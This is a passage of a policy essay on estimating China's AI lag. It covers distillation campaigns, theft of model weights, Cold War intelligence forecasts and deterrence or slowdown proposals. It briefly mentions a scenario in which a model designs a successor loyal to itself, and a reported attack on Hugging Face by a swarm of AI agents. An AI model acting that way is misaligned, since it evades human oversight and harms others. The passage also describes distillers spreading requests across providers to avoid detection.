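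Anthropic did not say when the three campaigns began or how soon it noticed them. Other evidence suggests that distillation had gone on for more than a year before the public accusation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, which Mahmood quoted in written testimony to the same committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". American companies had therefore noticed some distillation early but could not stop it.

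On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American AI models that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the activity had begun by late 2024, nearly two years before this advisory, the government's fullest public account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they gave separate periods for most of the companies, tracing Moonshot's campaigns to mid-2025 and Alibaba's to late 2025, and wrote that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they listed 18 American models that Moonshot had used.

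Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as writing that the companies spread their requests over many providers "to avoid single-point detection". When a provider closed one route, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. A single provider might therefore see only part of a campaign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun sharing data on such attempts in April, according to The Insider, and the agencies asked for more sharing. They also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never know why.

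The distillation campaigns can make a theft of weights seem either harder or easier to detect than it is. Distillation involves far less data. At four bytes a token, a billion tokens come to about 4 gigabytes, while a file of weights might be 10 terabytes, or 2,500 times larger. Companies still found the campaigns because they could study the requests. But the distillers also had to come back every day for months, which gave the companies many chances to see a pattern. Someone who steals the weights needs to succeed only once and may never contact the company's servers again.

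### What Chinese companies and officials answered

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to its report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. But the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

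China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory on 9 September, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of a double standard and of using its security agencies to help private companies. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

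Most of this reply is about whether distillation is wrong, and it does little to challenge the particular accounts, dates and models in the accusations. The ministry has a fair point that the method is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models, but the American complaint is about fake accounts, broken terms of use and scale. The American evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic has a commercial interest, and it used the episode to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have released the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust them about whose accounts these were.

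### Naming the thief

Anthropic could name companies because the distillers paid for accounts, and some of them apparently left clues to their identity in their requests. An intelligence service stealing weights would try much harder to hide its identity and might plant false clues. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that resembled North Korean code, and American officials later blamed Russia.

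Good attribution has also taken time. American agencies said in January 2021, three weeks after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, that it was "likely Russian in origin". The White House formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service in April, four months after the discovery. Officials presumably had a good idea earlier, and an agency with a source inside the foreign service might know at once. The President in AI 2027 retaliates much sooner. A government that waited four months to be as confident as the White House was in April 2021 would let the thief run the model for that long, which is longer than DeepCent's whole lag in the story.

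Knowing which company benefited doesn't establish what its government did. The three agencies wrote in the advisory only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". That was the most the United States would say publicly about the Chinese state's role, after nearly two years of activity and with company records to study. CyberScoop describes the role as tacit encouragement without direction from Beijing. The agencies may have had stronger secret evidence. They may also have softened their wording ahead of Xi Jinping's visit.

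### What a released model gives away

If a thief publicly released a stolen model's weights, the owner could compare them with the originals number by number. A direct copy would be obvious, and light further training would probably leave most of the numbers close to the originals. Only the owner could make this comparison, because it requires the original file. If the thief offered the model only as an online service, the owner would have to compare behaviour, such as unusual mistakes or odd responses to rare inputs, and the result would be less certain.

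Establishing where a model's abilities came from is much harder, as the argument over K3 shows. Soon after Moonshot released the model in July 2026, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis that found K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This is evidence that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But Claude's answers are all over the internet, and a developer could collect many of them without opening a Claude account. A model built from stolen Claude weights might also call itself Claude, so the test can't distinguish distillation from theft either.

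Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, went further on 22 July, writing that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. A pseudonymous commentator replied that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough. That claim is based on rumour, but the objection about timing is a good one, because a developer can't distill a model it can't yet access. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers also complained that the government had offered no evidence. In September the agencies repeated the accusation and listed Fable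 5 among Moonshot's targets, but CyberScoop did not report how they knew.

The Insider wrote that publishing K3's weights might clarify the model's origins. The weights could help rule out a direct copy, but they would help much less with distillation, since a distilled model has its own weights and may have a completely different design from the model it learned from.

### A stolen model run in secret

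None of these tests is possible if the thief keeps the stolen model to itself. A Chinese laboratory could use a stolen American model to write code, run experiments or prepare training data for its own models, all on its own machines. The owner would have no requests to study and no foreign model to test. Satellite images can't show which model a data centre is running. A sudden improvement in the rival's next release would be weak evidence of theft, since it might equally be due to better research, more chips or distillation.

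A stolen model could also take the rival further than distillation can. A thief who took an unreleased model would start level with the best American system and could improve on it, though the public lag might not change for months. The day the advisory came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast. This is too simple even for distillation, since a company can add its own research to what it copies, and it doesn't apply to the theft of an unreleased model.

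An agency might get a hint if the thief used the model carelessly. For instance, a cyberattack that no released model could have carried out might suggest that the attackers had a stolen one, but they could also have built a strong model themselves or been very good hackers. To learn that a rival was running a particular stolen file, an agency would almost certainly need a person inside the project or access to its internal messages and systems. A thief can test a stolen model repeatedly without anyone outside the building noticing. By contrast, the Soviet Union had to explode the bomb it built with stolen American designs to be sure it worked, and American aircraft could detect the fallout.

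## How accurate were past estimates of a rival's technology?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, though American analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. American aircraft detected the fallout within a week. The US government has since declassified many of its Cold War estimates of Soviet bombs, missiles and computers, so historians can compare them with what the agencies learned later. Some were wrong by years or by a factor of ten, and the errors went in both directions.

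### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the late 1940s, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had to judge when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946 it expected one between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the analysts kept refining this estimate and moved it further from the truth. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953 (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). ORE repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb.

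Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that October that the error was only a few months. That was roughly right for the earliest date, which was ten months too late, but the most probable date was almost four years too late. The British forecast, January 1951, was 16 months too late. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks.

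The CIA had expert analysts, many of them nuclear physicists and engineers who had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore based their estimates on the resources they thought the Soviets had, above all uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little ore of their own.

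The analysts based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb 31 months after that, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

ORE had better evidence but did not believe it. In January 1947, sources at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. From these shipments, the CIA calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE decided that the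 Soviets could not have enough ore to make that much and kept its estimate. The Soviets were already mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals, but Western agencies had no direct evidence of it. Henry Lowenhaupt, then a CIA scientist, blamed the mistake on hubris. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have trusted geological data more than reports from agents.

### What espionage explains

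As late as July 1950, ORE also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from their spies in the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's earliest date would then have been right, and the British forecast would have fallen in the middle of the range, but the CIA's most probable date would still have been two to three years too late. The undiscovered theft accounts for a quarter to a half of the CIA's original error, and the analysts' other assumptions account for the rest.

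In October 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson asked CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter how the Soviets could have found the best way to build a bomb without outside help. Hillenkoetter credited Soviet science. A few months later the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and spied for Moscow.

Steury adds that ORE also overlooked the advantage the Soviets had in knowing for certain that a bomb would work. The Americans had not known this when they started, so their timetable included work that a follower could skip. In late 2024, DeepSeek was in a similar position to the Soviets, because OpenAI had already shown that a model could learn to reason at length.

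### How air sampling found the test

The Soviet leaders wanted to keep their test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it. An explosion in the atmosphere throws radioactive particles into the wind, which can carry them thousands of kilometres. To catch these particles, the US Air Force had put filters on weather aircraft that flew regular routes over the northern Pacific. This system had been running routinely only since spring 1949, so it might well have missed a test a year earlier.

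On 3 September an aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians there found radioactive traces on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111, so the Air Force sent up more aircraft and had a contractor, Tracerlab, analyse the particles. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, tested a separate sample and found the products of nuclear fission, probably no more than a month old. The Navy found similar material in rainwater, and the British collected more from air passing north of Scotland. Analysts determined from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium, and they dated the explosion to the last days of August by tracing the debris back along the wind.

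Three days before Truman announced the test on 23 September, ORE produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although the Air Force had held the first filters for more than two weeks. The Air Force then overestimated Soviet capability. On 5 October it estimated that the Soviets could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the north-western United States, but according to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951.

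### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites followed soon after. According to a history by the CIA (1975), the American agencies then judged in a special estimate that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

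The agencies disagreed about how large the Soviet force would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts they had made in 1960 for the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Forecast made in 1960 by | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

In September 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. If that was right, the CIA had forecast 6 to 15 times the true number, the Air Force 8 to 20 times, and the Army and Navy at least twice. The longer-range forecasts were more accurate, at least at the low end. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a later forecast, gives 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. By that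 measure, the Army and Navy's 200 was roughly right but a year early, and the Air Force's 700 was more than three times too high.

The agencies knew that the Soviets had tested a missile, but had little direct evidence of how many they had deployed. Each agency therefore made its own assumptions about how fast Soviet factories would build them. The agencies' interests may have influenced these assumptions, since the Air Force would receive much of the money that Congress spent on catching up.

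Re-examining the same evidence did little to settle how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. After February 1960 the agencies extensively re-examined all the available evidence, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, and by May 1961 they were re-examining it again. On 6 September 1961 their estimates still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Their agreed figure was 50 to 100, which the memorandum described as probably too high. The estimate of 10 to 25 came later that month.

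New evidence, including photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites, settled the dispute. The satellites photographed large parts of the Soviet Union that aircraft had never covered. Launch sites for the early missiles were large and fixed, so analysts could check whether missiles were where they expected them to be. Reports of tests could not have shown that launchers did not exist. The CIA's history also credits human sources and intercepted communications. The same new information strongly supported the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which suggests that the agencies had not exaggerated everything.

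### Soviet computers, measured in years

American estimates of Soviet computing are the closest parallel to today's estimates of China's lag in AI, because the CIA also measured the gap in time. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each country first delivered civilian products that did the same job. CAISI uses a similar method when it looks for the American model that a new Chinese model matches.

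| Technology | American lead in 1985, by the CIA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

Soviet and American computers were easier to compare than AI models are because many Soviet machines were copies. The main Soviet mainframes, the Ryad series, followed IBM designs, and two Soviet minicomputers could run an American company's software without changes. An analyst who knew which machine the Soviets had copied could estimate the gap by subtracting the original's release date from the copy's.

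The method used only delivery dates, and the CIA thought the mainframe lag would be about four years longer if it also counted quality, quantity and price. The CIA also had to assume that civilian machines were a good guide to military ones, and the evidence for this was weak. In an earlier CIA memorandum's list of more than 1,200 Soviet computer installations, only 2 per cent belonged to military organisations, and the analysts thought secrecy had probably made the figure too low.

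That memorandum, the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), also contains a forecast that can be checked against later evidence. The Soviets made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 made in the United States. The CIA thought that if the Soviets could buy modern production equipment, they might be able to make a computer suitable for business data by 1975. It would be a copy of a machine that American companies had mastered in 1964, implying a lag of 11 years. In its 1985 assessment, the CIA found that Soviet Ryad machines had appeared seven or eight years after their IBM counterparts. The earlier forecast therefore seems to have overestimated the lag by about three years, although the IBM models did not all date from 1964.

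The 1985 assessment is harder to check because no single event revealed the true lag the way the 1949 test did for the bomb. Its general direction was right. In April 1988 the Pentagon still saw a sizeable American advantage in high-speed data processing and microelectronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having caught up. One forecast looks too pessimistic about Soviet progress. The CIA expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in every major computer technology by 1986, which was about two years away. Even if the Soviets had delivered nothing new, the lead could have grown by only one year each year, or about two years in total.

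Other estimates of the Soviet lag were similar. Time reported a lag of three to ten years when Washington was blocking the sale of a $13 million computer to Moscow. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites Western experts who put it at five to ten years or more, and the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* puts it as high as 15 years in some important areas of computing. This agreement only modestly supports the CIA's figures, because these experts may have relied on much the same information.

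The CIA's estimates were probably more accurate for computers than for bombs or missiles because it was mostly describing products that already existed. The gap was also so wide that an error of two or three years did not change the conclusion.

### The CIA's 1964 estimate of Soviet AI

In the 1964 report that Mulligan cites, the CIA concluded that Soviet AI research was about as advanced as American work and would probably progress at least as fast. The agency considered significant theoretical achievements highly probable within five years and thought Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment.

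The analysts relied mainly on published Soviet papers. These showed strong support from the government and the Communist Party, good scientists, and unusually free debate. About 1,000 people attended a 1962 conference in Moscow where researchers argued over whether a machine could think or be conscious. This was good evidence of ambition and talent, but weak evidence that the research would lead to working machines.

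The CIA's view of Soviet theory may have been fair, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had an AI programme in the 1970s and 1980s. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* places that programme within a wider effort to make Soviet government more rational. The prediction about engineers proved inaccurate. By 1970 the Soviet Union was making one computer for every 20 made in the United States, and even its largest machines had small memories. In 1971 the CIA attributed this lag to a Soviet economic system that was slow to turn good science into products.

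### What carries over to AI

The missile gap is an encouraging precedent for counting a rival's chips, because the agencies settled a long argument once they could see the missile sites. But launchers were nearly what the agencies wanted to measure, whereas chips are an input to a model, more like the uranium in the first case. Estimates based on an input fail if the rival has an unknown source of it, as the Soviets had in the Urals and Chinese developers may have in smuggled or rented chips.

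Analysts may also trust their own government's export controls too much. In March 1948 the CIA judged that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment, largely because it assumed that Western export controls were working. American officials made a similar mistake about Nvidia's chips in 2022.

Capacity can mislead in the opposite direction. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete computer memory factory in Yerevan, with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. The factory made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months because the Soviets supplied poor-quality metals. An estimate based on its capacity would have been more than 20 times too high.

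An undiscovered theft would distort an estimate of China's lag, much as espionage distorted the estimate of the Soviet bomb. An agency that considered only China's chips and talent would expect a long lag, and it might not know that a Chinese company had stolen an American model's weights. It would have less time to notice the theft than ORE had. In 1985 the CIA thought that Soviet engineers would need one to four years to work out how to copy an American microprocessor, but that even a novice could copy a computer program immediately. Copying model weights is much more like copying a program than copying a chip, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

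Analysts erred in both directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected their estimates. They underestimated Soviet technology when they reasoned from the American timetable and Western restrictions, as with the bomb and to some extent the mainframes, and overestimated it when they reasoned from Soviet ambition, as with missiles and AI. Both kinds of reasoning are common in arguments about China, where some people point to chip controls and others to Beijing's stated goals.

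### What doesn't carry over

Soviet nuclear weapons plants were deep inside the country, under the direct control of the interior ministry. Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China were "denied areas" to which spies and ordinary military reconnaissance had little access, so the agencies depended mainly on technical collection. Companies build today's frontier models, and most of them need customers and investors, so Chinese AI companies are much easier to approach than the Soviet plants were, though Beijing's travel rules are making their staff less so. Development by companies also makes it harder for American agencies to recruit experts. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates could hire people from the Manhattan Project, which was a government programme, but those who best understand frontier AI mostly work for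 companies.

Agencies can also test many of China's best models directly. The CIA could never do this with most Soviet technology, although an American company did examine a single Soviet microprocessor in 1978. CIA analysts took the specifications of the Ryad-2 mainframes from Soviet and East European publications, could not confirm any of them on a machine, and thought they were probably too optimistic. If DeepSeek had released only a paper about V4 Pro, without the weights, CAISI would have been in much the same position as the analysts who studied Ryad-2.

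The timescale is also much shorter for AI. The agencies took more than a year to correct their 1960 forecasts of Soviet missiles, but that delay did little harm to the accuracy of a forecast for 1963. The CIA's 1985 report used information available in November 1984 and appeared the following March. If a report on Chinese AI took as long, its information would be four months old when officials first read it, which is half the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

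## What changes if governments see a rival's progress only roughly?

A government that thinks a rival is closer than it is may race unnecessarily and accept dangers it had time to avoid. One that thinks the rival is further behind than it is may relax and then be shocked, as Washington was by DeepSeek's R1. The scenario AI 2027 illustrates the stakes of both mistakes with an October vote on whether to shelve Agent-4 and risk losing a two-month lead.

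Suppose the safety team needs three months without Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses a month of its lead for each month it waits. (Both are simplifying assumptions.) The result depends on the true lag and on the lag the committee believes in:

| The committee believes DeepCent is | If DeepCent is really two months behind | If DeepCent is really six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two months behind | It keeps Agent-4 and its lead | It keeps Agent-4, though it had time to stop |
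| Six months behind | It shelves Agent-4, and DeepCent overtakes | It shelves Agent-4 and still leads |

If the committee overestimates DeepCent's progress, it keeps a dangerous model running unnecessarily. In the story's race ending, that model designs a successor loyal to itself, which is much worse than losing a lead. If the committee underestimates DeepCent's progress, it loses the lead and may not find out until DeepCent has caught up. Its next decision could then be worse, because the White House has already asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, and frightened officials would be considering it in a hurry.

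Overestimates of a rival's progress are harder to expose than underestimates, which tend to come to light when the rival eventually releases something. If America races and finishes far ahead, officials can credit the racing, and nobody learns that the rival was never close. An analyst who fears embarrassment therefore has a reason to overestimate the rival. The missile gap was an unusual case because satellites showed fairly soon how few launchers the Soviets had.

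Underestimating a rival can also lead to overestimating it later. In an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after R1, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. He said the lesson for newcomers was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. That is a modest revision, but others revised their views much further. Qian thinks many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek and suspect that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss.

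Even if the committee had known the exact lag, it could not have known how long it could safely wait. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind but moving at half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. In October the executives argue as if only the lag mattered. In the slowdown ending, the two projects are level by December, presumably because giving up Agent-4 means going back to a weaker model. An agency would therefore have to estimate the rival's speed as well as its position, and speed is harder to infer from occasional releases.

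A better estimate probably would not have changed the vote, either. The people who refuse to risk a two-month lead in October also refuse to stop in November, when the lead has grown to three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have meant this as a comment on how people reason in a race, since they treat both a small lead and a growing one as reasons to continue.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

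*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making a race too dangerous to attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

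Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with a state whose rival is about to build a vastly more powerful AI. The state is in danger if the rival loses control of the AI, but also if the rival keeps control, because the rival could then dictate terms. It therefore has a reason to disable the project first. Developers know this, so they should expect sabotage if they make a bid for dominance, and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

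They set out a ladder of steps a state could take:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Damage the work secretly, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data.
3. Openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Strike the data centre physically.
5. Threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They argue that a developer couldn't escape these attacks by burying its data centre, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be open to hackers and insiders.

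The threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when to carry it out, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes this a condition of the scheme. The most worrying project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build their successors. From outside, a data centre doing this looks much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues list the surveillance of rival projects among their "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no technical fix. Yet they write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a false belief could trigger it.

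False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that an agency would notice 80 per cent of real cases but would also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 per cent

On these invented figures, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project seven times out of ten. Waiting for certainty would mean missing many of the real cases.

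Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps a saboteur keep an attack secret. But a developer who blames a bug won't feel deterred, and the saboteur may not know whether the attack worked. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve if nobody recognises the attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on a developer is easy, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough at most companies. They also oppose trying to make American companies secure against the strongest states, because it would take years and drive out Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most of these companies. Without that security, leaks would help keep the stalemate stable, because each side could see what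 the other was doing. But leaks from American companies mostly help Beijing, and Washington, with fewer ways into Chinese companies, would see less of the progress that is meant to trigger a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues' better answer is that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone. A company that only serves customers would have good reason to prove it. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine AI inspectors that would read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was obeying the agreed limits, though they call this speculative. A supporter could add that some uncertainty helps, because a developer that doesn't know what its rival believes will stay well short of anything that might provoke sabotage.

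I find the reply about inspections persuasive as long as the threat is credible, but the threat might not stay credible. In the AI 2027 scenario, American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail because its main site has no outside connections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, the threat would rest on ballistic missiles alone, leaving a dangerously unstable situation. It expects deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. It also considers deterrence most important if there is substantive evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage for the adversary is imminent. An agency would find that evidence the hardest to get.

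### Slowing down by as much as one leads

The proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) depends more directly on the size of the lag. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried about the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

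In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only as far as American companies' lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

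Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety research. Most estimates of the American lead are between four and nine months, which is too short to provide that much time unless the United States widens its lead or China slows down as well.

How long a slowdown could last depends on both sides' speeds:

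time until China catches up = lead / (Chinese speed − slowed American speed)

The lead here is measured in months of progress at the present American pace, and both countries' speeds are fractions of that pace. If the lead is eight months, American companies drop to half speed and Chinese companies continue at full speed, China catches up after 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. If the lead could be anywhere from five to eleven months, China could catch up in anywhere from 10 to 22 months. But if the slowdown also cut Chinese speed to three quarters, an eight-month lead would last 8 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 32 months. Spending those 32 months at half speed would delay American progress by 16 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei wants.

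A government needs to know how far Chinese progress depends on American progress, which may matter more than the size of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It argues that Chinese companies save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that Americans have proved, and paying less for training data first developed for American companies. If American companies produced less to copy, Chinese ones would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes a similar argument and adds that an American slowdown would leave less worth stealing.

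ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or methods would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it. This is encouraging for Amodei's plan, but the estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by following is less certain than the estimate of how far behind they are, because nobody can observe how fast they would move on their own.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies hold new models longer for safety tests. If they held them for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. But the rule could mislead anyone who relies on the public lag. If Chinese companies kept releasing models at their old pace, the public lag would shrink by six months even though American companies were as far ahead in private as before. Newspapers might well report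 that America had lost its lead because of the slowdown.

### Is any lead big enough?

Qian thinks the size of the lead is largely irrelevant. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed tighter export controls so that it would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody could give her a clear answer when she asked how far that was. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". She argues that without a specific target, the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

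She also argues that researchers returning to China and the country's plentiful electricity are weak evidence of a Chinese surge. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power doesn't make up for missing chips.

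A few conversations in Washington can't prove that officials would never consider any lead large enough, but public statements fit her account. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks concluded from his own estimate of the lead that "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said the United States was ahead and still opposed slowing down. Neither man named a lead that would be enough. If they have no such figure in mind, a more accurate estimate from the intelligence agencies would not change their decision.

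The people Qian criticises can reasonably reply that benchmarks measure released models, and that a government that can't see a rival's unreleased ones should keep some margin for error. This justifies a margin of a few months, perhaps more if Beijing started a secret state project, but not an unlimited one.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capabilities a US lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military dominance. An intelligence agency could hardly judge whether a lead was sufficient without answers to these questions, which are mostly for policymakers to settle.

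Widening the lead also has drawbacks. NDTV notes that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which go into products such as missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. China's government also objects to the aim. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials who saw the aim this way would have little reason to let inspectors into a data centre.

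### Could an agreement with China be verified?

Amodei's third step would remove the limit on a slowdown, because both sides would slow down together. He acknowledged in September that compliance would be hard to verify. But top American officials doubted that any AI agreement with China could be credibly enforced or verified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, which described their views in the week before Xi Jinping's visit on 24 September. Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all.

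The same officials were also interested in China's intentions. China's spy chief had published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and one American official told the paper that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also thought Beijing was becoming more concerned about losing control of AI. But Daniel Remler of CNAS, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thought it a "huge leap" to infer that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, particularly while it believed it was behind.

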